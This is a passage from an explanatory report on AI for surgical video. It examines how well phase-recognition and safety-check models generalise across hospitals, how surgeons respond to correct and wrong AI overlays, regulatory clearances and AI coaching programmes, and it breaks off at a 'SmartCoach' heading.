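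Lavanchy and colleagues attribute the losses to differences in both appearance and workflow. They also tested the image network alone, which classifies each frame separately and so cannot depend on the order of phases. In Strasbourg, its accuracy fell 25 points, from 82.5% to 57.3%, and the full system lost 26. Most of the drop there must therefore come from differences in the picture or in which phases the surgeons performed, rather than from the order of phases. Labelling habits probably mattered little, because the same two surgeons labelled the whole collection.

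Training on both hospitals gave roughly the same performance overall as training on one, although the abstract describes it as an improvement. F1 rose by two points in Strasbourg and fell by two in Bern, even though the combined training set was twice as large. The result is still useful to hospitals because it shows that 40 labelled local operations can recover most of the performance lost at a new hospital. It does not show how the combined model would perform at a third hospital.

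The model scored lower in Bern than in Strasbourg, even after training on videos from both hospitals. Many of the Bern operations lacked some phases, and people also found the Bern videos harder to label. *Proposal and multicentric validation of a laparoscopic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass surgery ontology* reports that human raters agreed on the steps with a kappa of 0.76 in Bern and 0.85 in Strasbourg. For whole phases, kappa was 0.95 in Bern and 0.97 in Strasbourg.

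### ZEN and ten local operations

One response to domain shift is to train on far more varied video. *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures* (Park, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with ZEN, a model developed at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. ZEN first learned general features from 4.3 million frames without human labels, by imitating the output of two other surgical models. The frames came from more than 4,780 videos of over 21 kinds of operation. Most of the videos were public, and 100 videos of liver surgery came from the centre.

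On MultiBypass140, ZEN reached 89.4% accuracy and an F1 of 72.7% after training on labelled videos from both hospitals. (Zhang and colleagues list its accuracy as 73%, which matches its F1.) The 2024 system scored 87.9% and 71.3% when trained and tested on both hospitals, so the improvement is small. The test also does not measure how ZEN performs at new hospitals, because ZEN had learned from 80 of the collection's videos beforehand.

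Park and colleagues count AutoLaparo, the set of 21 womb removal videos, as external because ZEN's first stage of training did not include it. But they then trained ZEN on ten of the videos with their phase labels, used five for checks and tested it on the other six. This is closer to a test of local adaptation than to external validation.

| Accuracy on AutoLaparo | ZEN | Network first trained on everyday photographs |
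|---|---|---|
| Whole system trained on the local videos | 83.1% | 76.7% |
| Image network left unchanged, only the later stage trained | 85.4% | 72.7% |
| No local labels | 33.0% | Not tested |

Training a system on videos of other surgery clearly helps when a hospital can label only a few operations, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the test used just six videos.

Most of ZEN's drop to 33.0% seems to come from the lack of phase labels rather than from the unfamiliar hospital. Without local labels, ZEN had to match each frame to a written description of the phases. The same method scored only 44% on Cholec80, even though ZEN had been trained on other videos from that set.

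### Surg-R1 at hospitals it had not seen

In *Surg-R1*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained it on 2.8 million frames from 23 public datasets, then on about 320,000 written examples of reasoning. They tested it on further videos from five institutions, which they call external.

The model's training data included videos from Strasbourg, in the Cholec80 and MultiBypass140 datasets. The public training sets that Jiang and colleagues list do not appear to include videos from the Renji, West China or Nanfang hospitals in China, so those hospitals are better tests of how the model performs somewhere new. The table compares phase recognition in gallbladder surgery. Average recall is the share of each phase's frames that the model identifies correctly, averaged over the phases.

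| Test videos | Hospital in the training data? | Accuracy | Average recall | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholec80 | Yes | 80.9% | 67.3% | 55.9% |
| Further videos from Strasbourg | Yes | 79.8% | 61.5% | 47.8% |
| Renji Hospital, Shanghai | No | 57.7% | 62.5% | 41.2% |

Accuracy was 22 percentage points lower at Renji than on the additional Strasbourg videos, yet average recall was slightly higher. This could happen if the Strasbourg test contained more frames from phases the model recognises well, since such a mix would raise accuracy but not average recall, which gives every phase the same weight. The fall in accuracy therefore probably exaggerates the effect of the new hospital, though the lower Jaccard index still suggests some loss of performance. Instrument recognition fell further, from an average precision of 87.8% on public videos to 51.9% at Renji.

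Surg-R1 was still much more accurate at Renji than the next best model, which had an accuracy of 31.4%. The comparison excludes GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro because privacy rules prevented the researchers from sending hospital video to commercial services.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the model on the critical view of safety and describe its accuracy as approaching expert level. Averaged across the three criteria, its accuracy was 92.5% at West China and 87.4% at Nanfang. The Nanfang percentages are consistent with a test of only 29 images, or 87 answers. Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model from Meta, scored 81.6% at Nanfang, which would be five fewer correct answers.

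On one criterion, Surg-R1 tied with four other models at Nanfang and beat them by half a point at West China. Those four scored the same as one another at each hospital, probably because each gave the same answer every time. The test therefore gives almost no evidence that Surg-R1 can tell a safe view from an unsafe one on that criterion.

Neither team repeated the exchange between Bern and Strasbourg, so there is no direct measure of how much of that gap the newer models have closed.

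### From adults to children

A study in Argentina tested a critical-view detector on younger patients than those it was trained on. TranSpread's press release *Virtual eyes in the operating room* (2026) says that researchers trained the software on more than 1,000 images from 346 operations on adults, then ran it live during 50 gallbladder removals in patients aged 6 to 18. The operating hospital sent its video over Zoom to a second hospital 21 kilometres away, where the software marked four structures and sounded an alert when all four were visible at once.

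Two expert surgeons reached the same conclusion as the system in every case without seeing its output. The view was complete in 38 operations and incomplete in 12. This is encouraging for extending the system from adults to children and for using it on video sent through an ordinary conferencing service.

The study is weaker evidence of how the software would perform in new hospitals. In the press release, "across hospitals" refers to the video link, and the release does not say where the adult videos came from. The study also tested the software on only 12 incomplete views, so even with no errors, it could wrongly approve up to about a quarter of such views. Three cases with transmission problems were excluded, though they would count as failures in routine use. The researchers want larger tests at several centres, including patients with severe inflammation or unusual anatomy.

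### Test operations that are not new

Even the drop between hospitals can be hard to see if the score at the original hospital is inflated. One cause is data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the software during training. Shuffling frames before dividing them into training and test sets causes leakage on a large scale. If a developer takes one frame per second and puts a random 80% in the training set, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the two frames next to a typical test frame is in the training set (1 − 0.2²).

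*Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding* (Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 188 studies of keyhole and robotic abdominal surgery, most of them on the recognition of instruments or anatomy. In 56 of the studies (29.8%), researchers had divided the data by frame, so frames from one patient's video could appear in both the training and test data. In another 23, researchers did not make clear how they had divided the data or whether the test data were new.

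Leakage can also occur between datasets with different names. CholecT50, a dataset used to test recognition of surgical actions, takes 45 of its 50 videos from Cholec80, so a model trained on Cholec80 may be tested on operations from its training data. Park and colleagues avoided this by testing ZEN on the ten CholecT50 videos that were not in its training data.

### How many observations are in 100,000 frames?

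The other flaw is to count correlated frames from one operation as separate evidence, which makes a score look more certain than it is. Suppose 100,000 test frames come from ten operations. A standard formula gives the number of independent frames that would carry the same information:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of frames, m is the number per operation, and ρ measures how alike the results are within an operation. If ρ is 0, all 100,000 frames count as independent observations. If ρ is 1, the system gets either every frame in an operation right or every frame wrong, so the frames count as only ten observations, one per operation.

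The Bern results allow a rough estimate of ρ. Accuracy there averaged 85.3%, with a standard deviation of 13.2 points between operations. Dividing the variance between operations by the total variance of right and wrong answers gives

ρ = 0.132² / (0.853 × 0.147) = 0.14

At this value, 100,000 frames from ten operations give about as much information as 70 independent frames. The Bern test had roughly 87,000 frames from 20 operations. Its margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points if every frame were treated as independent, but it is about 6 points when based on the variation between operations. A developer who used the smaller margin could report a chance difference as an improvement.

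A thousand operations from one hospital can show very precisely how well the software performs there, but they provide only one observation of how it performs at a new hospital. MultiBypass140 contains 140 operations from only two hospitals, so the size of the performance losses measured on it may not be typical.

### How rarely researchers test elsewhere

Carstens and colleagues found that 19 of the 188 studies they reviewed (10.1%) tested a model on existing data from other centres or sources. In 133 (70.7%), all the data came from one institution, and in another 30 the number of institutions was unclear. Code was available for 56 studies (29.8%). Without the code or the trained model, another hospital can't check a published result on its own videos.

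Much of this research also relies on videos of the same operations. Of the 121 studies that used public data, 68 used Cholec80 or a dataset derived from it. In *Use of artificial intelligence in the analysis of digital videos*, King, Fowler and colleagues (2025) point out that the operations in Cholec80, performed by 13 surgeons, mostly follow a simple sequence and may lack the complications of everyday surgery. Of the 122 studies in their review, 97 used a single dataset and 54 did not report how many centres had contributed data.

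A few systems have been tested outside the hospitals they were trained on, including SAIS at two further hospitals and DeepSkill on German videos. In the SAGES contest, which used videos from 24 countries, the entry that won for robustness still lost almost ten points under less familiar conditions.

### What a hospital can check for itself

A hospital can test software on videos of its own operations before relying on it. The best test set is a series of consecutive recent operations, because people who select videos by hand may leave out the difficult ones. Two surgeons should label the videos using written definitions, without seeing the software's output. How often they disagree will show how much accuracy is reasonable to expect. The hospital should also keep these videos from the supplier, who may otherwise use them to train a later version of the software.

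The number of operations matters more than the hours of video. If a safety check is right in 45 of 50 operations, its true accuracy could be from about 78% to 97%. If it is right in 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%. A local test of this size can assess phase recognition or a safety check, but it will contain too few serious injuries to show whether software detects them. For live systems, a period in shadow mode would also show how many false alarms occur per operation.

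If the local score is poor, the Bern and Strasbourg results suggest that retraining on labelled local videos could help. Retraining takes surgeons' time and usually the supplier's cooperation, and the hospital then needs a fresh set of operations for the next test.

If the supplier later updates the software, the hospital can run the new version on the same stored videos, so any change in the output must come from the update. Stored videos can't show the effect of a new camera or surgical technique, so the hospital must record and label new ones after those changes.

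Between such tests, staff can track the software's output without labelling any videos. The platform in Tel Aviv recorded that surgeons had achieved the critical view in 55% of operations. At a hospital with 50 such operations a month, that figure would vary by chance between about 41% and 69%, so one month's data would reveal only a large change. A clear fall could mean either that the software had become worse or that surgeons were achieving the view less often, and someone would have to watch a sample of the videos to find out which.

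## Does AI assistance help surgeons during an operation, and what happens when it is wrong?

In experiments with recorded operations, coloured overlays have helped surgeons notice injuries and choose safer places to cut. No study has shown that live assistance makes surgery safer for patients. Wrong advice can badly distort judgement, but the clearest measurements of this come from radiologists reading breast X-rays, not surgeons.

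Researchers have tested assistance in four ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in another.

| Kind of study | What happens | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Video experiment | Surgeons judge recordings with or without the software's output | Whether the output changes what they notice or decide |
| Shadow mode | The software runs during real operations, but the team can't see its output | Whether it keeps up, and how often it is wrong |
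| Live display | The surgeon sees the output while operating | Whether a team can work with it |
| Trial with patients | Researchers randomly assign surgeons or patients to surgery with or without the software | Whether the surgery or its results improve |

Most of the evidence that assistance helps comes from video experiments. Cosma and colleagues sorted 39 studies of AI for gallbladder removal by the furthest stage each had reached.

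| Furthest stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Early experiment without a clearly independent test | 5 |
| Test on held-back data from the same source | 19 |
| Test on later data, on outside data or at several centres | 8 |
| Live or shadow-mode use in the operating room | 6 |
| Monitoring after hospitals had adopted the software | 1 |
| Comparison showing a benefit to patients | 0 |

None of the 39 studies found fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients. The only monitoring study followed three hospitals that adopted a system called SurgSmart. Scores for the critical view of safety rose, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure injuries. There is also less independent work than the counts suggest, because a few research groups produced many of the studies.

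### 150 surgeons look for an injury

The most informative video experiment tested EUREKA, software from the Tokyo company Anaut that colours chosen organs on the picture. Ryu and colleagues randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five clips with or without the colours. One of the ten researchers works for Anaut but took no part in the analysis, and Anaut has funded other research by Ryu.

The clips lasted two to three minutes and came from keyhole bowel surgery at two Japanese hospitals. Three showed real injuries:

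- In a routine cancer operation, heat from an instrument damaged a ureter. The team didn't notice, and the patient needed a stent after doctors found the injury two days later.
- In a difficult rectal cancer operation, the surgeon cut a ureter. The team discovered this later in the operation and repaired it.
- While freeing the bowel near the spleen, a surgeon damaged the pancreas. The patient later developed a leak of pancreatic fluid, which healed with fasting and antibiotics.

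The other two clips showed similar scenes without an injury. Each surgeon watched every clip once at normal speed, clicked when they thought an injury had happened and picked the organ from a list. They could also name an injury after the clip ended. Ryu and colleagues separately counted the surgeons who clicked during the 10 to 18 seconds when the harmful movements occurred.

| Clip | Result | Without overlay | With overlay |
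|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | Named the injured organ | 22.7% | 40.0% |
| | Marked it as it happened | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | Named the injured organ | 28.0% | 50.7% |
| | Marked it as it happened | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Pancreas | Named the injured organ | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| | Marked it as it happened | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| No injury, near the ureter | Reported an injury or other adverse event | 9.3% | 12.0% |
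| No injury, near the pancreas | Reported an injury or other adverse event | 20.0% | 12.0% |

The overlay clearly helped with the ureter, with gains of 17 percentage points in the routine operation (95% confidence interval 3 to 32) and 23 points in the difficult one (7 to 38). For the pancreas, the interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 21, so the experiment does not show whether the overlay helped.

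Even with the overlay, about half or more of the surgeons never identified the ureteral injury, and at most one in five marked it as it happened. Of those who did identify it, 15 of 30 in the routine operation and 24 of 38 in the difficult one did not mark it during the harmful movements. Late recognition is still useful, because a surgeon who notices a damaged ureter before closing can repair it in the same operation. That might have spared the first patient two days with an undetected injury.

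False reports did not differ significantly between the groups, but with 75 surgeons in each, the results for the uninjured ureter are compatible with an increase of up to about 13 points. Ryu and colleagues also told participants to click only when they believed an injury had already happened, so the experiment didn't measure how often the colours would make a surgeon stop and check during an operation.

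#### Why the colours helped

The overlay revealed the injuries only indirectly. In the routine operation, the software failed to colour the injured part of the ureter, but surgeons could see urine leaking from a spot beyond the coloured stretch. In the difficult operation, no cut end was visible. When the surgeon let go of the tissue, the coloured ureter no longer lined up with the layer where the surgeon had been cutting, and an attentive viewer could work out that something was wrong.

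The colours may simply have made people look at the ureter. Ryu and colleagues did not test a hand-drawn outline or a plain arrow, either of which might have worked as well. They also know of no published accuracy figures for this ureter model. A related model for womb removal had a Dice coefficient of about 0.51, so its outline overlapped only loosely with the surgeons' outline.

Surgeons could also have guessed part of the answer from the colours, since the software marked the ureter in the ureter clips and the pancreas in the pancreas clips. But if they had just named whatever was coloured, false reports should have risen sharply in the clips without an injury, and they didn't.

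#### Who benefited

Of the 150 surgeons, 53 held Japan's certificate in keyhole surgery. The table shows how often each group named the injured organ.

| Clip | Certified, without overlay | Certified, with overlay | Uncertified, without overlay | Uncertified, with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 15.4% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 50.0% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 34.6% | 44.4% | 24.5% | 54.2% |
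| Pancreas | 84.6% | 70.4% | 63.3% | 81.3% |

The gains were larger among uncertified surgeons. The difference in gains between the two groups could easily be due to chance for the ureter, but it was statistically significant for the pancreas, where certified surgeons did worse with the overlay than without it. Ryu and colleagues suggest that colours may sometimes distract experienced surgeons from their usual way of searching a scene. This is speculative because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number and only 53 certified surgeons took part.

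Each type of injury was also represented by a single operation. Adding reviewers would make the result for each clip more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the overlay would help with another patient's ureter.

### Trainees choose where to cut

A smaller experiment at Keio University in Tokyo looked at the stage before any harm occurs. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, describe software for gallbladder removal that colours two areas. One is the "alert zone", tissue around the main bile duct that lies below a line between fixed landmarks. The other is the surface of the gallbladder, which the surgeon should follow while separating the organ from the liver.

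Ten trainees in their fifth or sixth year after medical school watched a ten-second clip from each of ten operations and answered a question about its last frame. Half saw the overlay in the first five operations and the other half in the last five, so each percentage below is based on 50 answers.

| Question | Without overlay | With overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a safe place for the first cut? | 58% | 90% |
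| Where is the edge of the gallbladder surface? | 70% | 92% |

The discussion section of the same article gives different figures (64% and 62% without the overlay, 90% and 88% with it), but the gain is large in both sets.

The result also partly reflects the test's design, because the correct answer about the first cut depended on a safety rule that the overlay drew on the screen. It shows that trainees can use a good drawing, but a test on cases where the drawing was wrong would have been more informative. All the videos came from one hospital, and Sonoda and colleagues left out patients with moderate or severe inflammation, for whom they say the system has yet to be proven useful.

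The Keio software shows the alert zone in green, although many people read green as permission to proceed. Cosma and colleagues warn designers against any "green-light" message that implies a surgeon may divide tissue.

Their review also describes an experiment in which surgeons judged anatomy before and after seeing an overlay. The overlay changed 26.9% of their answers, and reviewers later judged 70% of those changes to be safer. The remaining changes, about 8% of all answers, made the decision no safer or made it worse.

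### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that surgeons could passively accept an incorrect recommendation. Researchers can measure this bias only by deliberately giving people wrong advice, which neither Ryu's experiment nor the one at Keio did.

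*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
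|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped to some extent, but even very experienced readers were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. These drops may be larger or smaller in surgery. A radiologist choosing between neighbouring categories has little to go on besides a still image, while a surgeon can pull on a duct, clear more tissue or look from another angle. But a surgeon who acts on a bad suggestion can't undo the cut, whereas a radiologist can review the image again the next day.

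The radiologists also weren't using a real AI product. The researchers chose the mistakes, which may have been easier or harder to spot than those of working software. Surgical video moves, too, so surgeons may notice an error if the overlay flickers or jumps.

#### Good on average, harmful in hard cases

Software can improve decisions overall and still make them worse where they matter most. Suppose surgeons working alone choose correctly 60% of the time. With a correct overlay they reach 90%, and with a wrong one they fall to 20%. If a share w of overlays is wrong, the share of correct decisions is

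0.90 × (1 − w) + 0.20 × w

In easy operations, where perhaps 5% of overlays are wrong, this gives 86.5%. In operations with severe inflammation, where half might be wrong, it gives 55%, below the 60% that surgeons manage alone. If one operation in ten is this difficult, the overall figure is still about 83%, so the software would look successful in a study that reported only the average.

The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The commercial safety check in Tel Aviv was much less accurate on diseased gallbladders, and the Keio team excluded such cases. Experiments should therefore report results separately for easy and difficult operations.

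#### Who is most exposed

Inexperienced surgeons may benefit most from a correct overlay and also be the least likely to reject a wrong one. In *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality?*, novices rated overlays more leniently than experienced surgeons did. Participating surgeons also complained of unstable outlines and marked structures that did not exist, faults that often did not show up in the usual overlap scores.

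Many surgeons have not yet been able to learn where these tools fail. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 surgeons on five continents. About 79% had never used AI during an operation, and 83% rated their own knowledge of it as average or lower. Yet 75.5% said they would feel confident relying on a clinically validated tool. They found recognising anatomy and detecting risk the most useful functions, but errors in these could also do the most damage.

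### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to tell the surgeon how far to trust each output. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* tested this with 70 clinicians, of whom 64 finished. They watched clips of surgery through the nose and outlined the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland, first alone and then with the option of using the software's outline.

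Half saw a basic version. The others also received an explanation of the model, its earlier publications and a label on each outline showing how reliable it was. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each clip.

| Median result | Basic version | With explanation and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when the software did best | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Trust when the software did worst | 3.67 | 3.00 |
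| Trust in the final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 |

The additions lowered trust when the software did badly and left it unchanged when the software did well. Trust therefore matched the software's performance better, but this did not lead to clearly better work. In both the best and the worst clip, the software improved participants' outlines by about the same amount in the two groups. The only sign of a safety benefit was that scores varied less in the group with labels when the software was inaccurate. The middle half of participants' Dice scores then spanned 0.07 in that group and 0.21 in the basic group, so fewer people with labels may have drawn very inaccurate outlines.

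The researchers added the labels, the explanation and the publications all at once, so nobody can tell which made the difference. A confident label on a wrong outline could also do more harm than no label, and the probabilities that surgical software produces are often poorly calibrated.

Explanations can also backfire. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, then with advice and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. According to the report, AI can mislead radiologists and make the error more persuasive. Six radiologists are too few to show how large this effect is, but the concern also applies to surgical language models that write out their reasons, such as ReasonCVS.

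Cosma and colleagues also recommend that software show nothing when the picture is too poor to judge, that surgeons be able to hide the overlay, and that training include examples of the software's mistakes. These proposals are sensible, but the review found few live studies that recorded how often surgeons overrode the software or how teams dealt with its failures.

Whether surgeons form their own judgement before seeing the software's output may also matter. In the pituitary experiment, clinicians committed to their own outline before they saw the software's. A surgeon could do the same at a planned pause, for example by judging the critical view before turning on the automated check. This would take a few seconds and give the surgeon an independent judgement to compare with the software's result. It would not work for continuous overlays, which the surgeon sees before forming a judgement.

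### In the operating room

#### SurgFlow's three operations

Cosma and colleagues report that SurgFlow, a set of networks built by the CAMMA research group in Strasbourg, ran in shadow mode during three gallbladder removals.

SurgFlow identified the phase of the operation, tracked instruments, outlined the anatomy and checked the critical view, all at the same time, according to its developers' account in BJS Academy, *AI assistance in the operating room*. Ordinary operating rooms lack the computing power for this, so the team used a dedicated NVIDIA computer supplied under a research partnership. The developers also streamed one of the operations to an audience.

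In the three operations, several demanding networks kept up with live surgery, but three cases are too few to measure how often the output is wrong. The developers report that surgeons, staff and viewers thought such predictions could be useful, but say that researchers need to understand how to fit them into surgeons' work before anyone argues for clinical use.

#### Surgeons who could see the output

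Some teams have shown the AI's output to surgeons during operations. A Japanese programme displayed landmarks during 10 and then 20 gallbladder removals. In a more recent study, *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy*, surgeons had an AI overlay on screen while removing part of the stomach in 15 consecutive patients.

The system processed each frame in about 32 milliseconds, and no surgeon reported a noticeable delay or found the overlay distracting. Surgeons scored their workload at 27 on a standard scale from 0 to 100, and rated the system's ease of use at 78 out of 100. Two patients had complications, an infected wound and bleeding in the abdomen, and both recovered without another operation.

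The researchers conclude that the system did not substantially add to the surgeons' workload, but this is hard to know without a comparison group. The same surgeons might have reported a score of 20 or 35 without the system. The researchers also say that the software's occasional mistakes did not affect decisions, because surgeons kept making their own assessments. But surgeons who have been misled usually don't know it, so their own accounts are a weak test for automation bias.

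A better test would compare what surgeons did in the seconds after correct and incorrect output. Live studies could make this comparison from their recordings with little extra work. They could also log how often surgeons ignored the output, which would give an early sign of alarm fatigue.

### A randomised trial in Toronto

The University Health Network in Toronto is running a trial that compares gallbladder removal with and without live AI. Its registration, *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (NCT07186803), describes 10 surgeons or senior trainees and 50 patients at two hospitals. The trial randomly assigns surgeons to work with or without the software, and each surgeon performs five operations.

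Surgeons in the AI group can view the output of two models on a monitor, switch between them or turn them off. A research coordinator runs the software. Expert surgeons then review the recordings without knowing which group each came from, and judge whether the operating surgeon obtained the critical view of safety. The researchers will also measure how much of the dissection took place above a safety line, collect surgeons' opinions and check patients' records for 30 days.

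A listing on the trial website Syfrah names the two models as GoNoGoNet, which colours areas where it is safe or dangerous to cut, and DeepCVS, which assesses the critical view. It gives June 2026 as the expected completion date for the main measurements. The registration still lists the trial as enrolling and contains no results.

Both models make frequent mistakes, so the trial will also test how surgeons cope with them. Cosma and colleagues report that on outside data, GoNoGoNet found only 52% of the area that experts considered safe. Its overall accuracy was still 92%, probably because of the large background that belongs to neither zone. DeepCVS had a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

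GoNoGoNet also analysed recordings of 11 operations in which a surgeon injured the bile duct. More of the surgeons' movements fell outside the zone it marked as safe than in 11 safe operations. But some of the movements that caused the injuries were in areas it marked as safe, while others were in areas it marked as dangerous or left unmarked.

#### What 50 operations can show

The trial is small even for its main question. Suppose surgeons without the software obtain the critical view in 40% of operations. With 25 operations in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the software raised that rate to about 78%. The true requirement is higher, because operations by one surgeon resemble one another. If ρ, the measure of similarity within a group, is 0.1 for operations by the same surgeon, 25 operations by five surgeons carry about as much information as

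25 / (1 + 4 × 0.1) = 18

independent ones. A disappointing result would therefore not rule out a useful effect, and a single unusually careful surgeon could shift the result for a whole group.

Surgeons also know whether they are using the monitor. Knowing that reviewers will grade the critical view may make them try harder, but this should apply equally to the control group, so it would not by itself bias the comparison. The monitor may, however, remind surgeons to pause and check, whatever it displays. A trial could separate this effect from that of the AI's output by giving the control group a simple written prompt, which would cost far less than a neural network.

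A trial of this size cannot show whether the software prevents injuries. Even at the highest rate of major bile duct injury that Cosma and colleagues give, 0.36%, 50 operations would produce about 0.2 injuries on average. Researchers would need about 13,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Cosma and colleagues suggest introducing the software at different hospitals in stages and following patients through registries, which could make it possible to study that many operations.

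### What regulators have cleared

A regulator clears a device for a stated use, and in the United States most AI devices can be cleared without proof that patients do better. Under the usual route, 510(k), a company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a list compiled by the consultancy Innolitics, 84 of the 86 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in the second quarter of 2026 took this route. For a new type of device with no equivalent, a company can use the "de novo" route if the risk is low or moderate.

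Recent decisions on software for surgical or endoscopic video cover narrow tasks.

| Product | Decision | Task |
|---|---|---|
| TESSA (Smith+Nephew) | De novo, July 2026 | Lays a 3D model made from the patient's scans over live video of a joint |
| Instrument Exit Point on Touch Surgery Aide (Covidien) | 510(k), June 2026 | Concerns instruments in the picture, to judge by its name |
| MAGENTIQ-COLO (Magentiq Eye) | 510(k), April 2026 | Marks possible polyps during colonoscopy |
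| ScoPilot (Moon Surgical) | Approved plan for future updates | Moves the camera to follow the surgeon's instruments |

TESSA comes closest to guiding surgeons as they operate. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) reports that the system is meant for navigation in keyhole joint surgery, but its claim is limited to work on the thigh bone during reconstruction of the anterior cruciate ligament in the knee. Bone keeps its shape, so a model made before the operation should still fit during it. Soft organs such as the gallbladder move and stretch as the surgeon works, which makes the same approach much harder in the abdomen.

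The FDA's letter (2026) classes the Covidien product with endoscopes and their accessories. ScoPilot responds to the surgeon's movements, and Medical Device Developments' *FDA approves AI advancements in Moon Surgical's Maestro system* does not describe it as judging anatomy. The approved plan lets the company release new versions within agreed limits, so hospitals using the software will need to know when it changes.

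By these descriptions, none of the four products confirms the critical view of safety, warns that an injury has occurred or indicates that a structure is safe to cut. Ryu and colleagues call EUREKA "commercially available", but a product can be sold for one purpose, such as showing anatomy, without any regulator having accepted that it prevents injuries. A hospital considering such software should compare the wording of its authorised use with what staff expect it to do.

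The rules may soon become more specific. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that guidance on AI and surgical robots is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In Europe, some systems that recognise anatomy may have to meet the rules for high-risk AI as well as those for medical devices. Companies would then have to provide for human oversight and monitor performance after sale.

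## Do trainees and surgeons improve with AI feedback?

Surgeons who receive AI feedback improve on the measures it covers. In one hospital's programme and one small randomised trial, they obtained the critical view of safety much more often afterwards. In simulators, AI tutors have taught medical students about as well as human experts. But none of these studies showed fewer injuries to patients, and in several, the software that gave the feedback also scored the results.

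### Feedback on real operations

Three studies followed practising surgeons doing keyhole gallbladder removals. Fried, Ortenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical Intelligence Can Lead to Higher Adoption of Best Practices*, describe a quality programme in Tel Aviv. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance*, tested in China a coaching scheme called SmartCoach. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) covers a system that checks the view during surgery.

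| | Tel Aviv programme | SmartCoach | SurgSmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after | Randomised trial | Before and after |
| Size | 46 surgeons, 279 operations | 18 surgeons, 90 operations | 18 surgeons at three hospitals |
| Comparison | The same departments' earlier operations | Surgeons who studied alone | Scores before the system arrived |
| Critical view obtained | From 39.2% to 69.2% | From 11% to 78% (self-study: from 0% to 11%) | Scores rose for 15 of 18 surgeons |
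| Who scored the result | The software that gave the feedback | Surgeons scored overall performance; unclear for the critical view | Not stated in the abstract |

#### A goal, two meetings and a platform

In Tel Aviv, the first figure covers December 2022 to February 2023, and the second covers June to August 2023. In March, the heads of two surgical departments set a goal of 75%, announced it at two meetings and showed everyone how to look up their own results on Theator's platform. Ortenzi, Dayan and colleagues (2024), in a conference abstract on the same programme, give the goal as 70%. The rate reached 75.7% in August, but the average for the last three months was just below both goals.

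The hospital had used the platform for several years before this, so access to the software alone had not produced a high rate. The goal and the meetings may have mattered more. When Fried presented the results, the surgeon Carla Pugh suggested that the department had mainly reached a consensus on what the view should look like. Abe Fingerhut, another surgeon, raised the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because someone is watching. Fried replied that the monitoring is permanent, so the effect could last. A lasting effect may be enough for a hospital, but it would not show whether surgeons learned anything from the feedback itself.

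The surgeons averaged only six operations each over the nine months, and Fried and colleagues did not analyse the surgeons individually, so some of the rise could come from a change in who was operating. Six of the eight authors work for Theator or advise it.

#### Why it matters who scores the result

The rise in Tel Aviv is based entirely on judgements by Theator's own platform. The experts who reviewed the programme's videos for Dayan and colleagues found the view more often than the platform had. But the study reports the experts' judgements only as totals for the whole nine months, so they don't show whether the experts also saw a rise.

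If p is the share of operations in which the experts would say the surgeon obtained the view, the platform records a rate of

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If the platform's sensitivity (69.6%) and specificity (86.1%) stayed the same throughout, the recorded rise from 39% to 69% would correspond to a larger true rise, from about 45% to 99%.

The platform could record the same rise even if surgeons did not improve. If the true rate stayed at 74%, the experts' overall figure, the platform would show this rise if it recognised 48% of the achieved views at the start and 88% at the end. This could happen if surgeons learned to satisfy the platform's strict rule against dissecting after the first cut. Most of the rise came from the two-structures criterion, which that rule probably affects most. It went from 42.2% to 74.7%, while the other two criteria were above 80% from the start.

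Learning to finish dissecting before the first cut is a good habit, but it is a smaller change for a surgeon than going from an unsafe view to a safe one. The actual change was probably somewhere between the two, and splitting the experts' verdicts by month would show where.

#### SmartCoach

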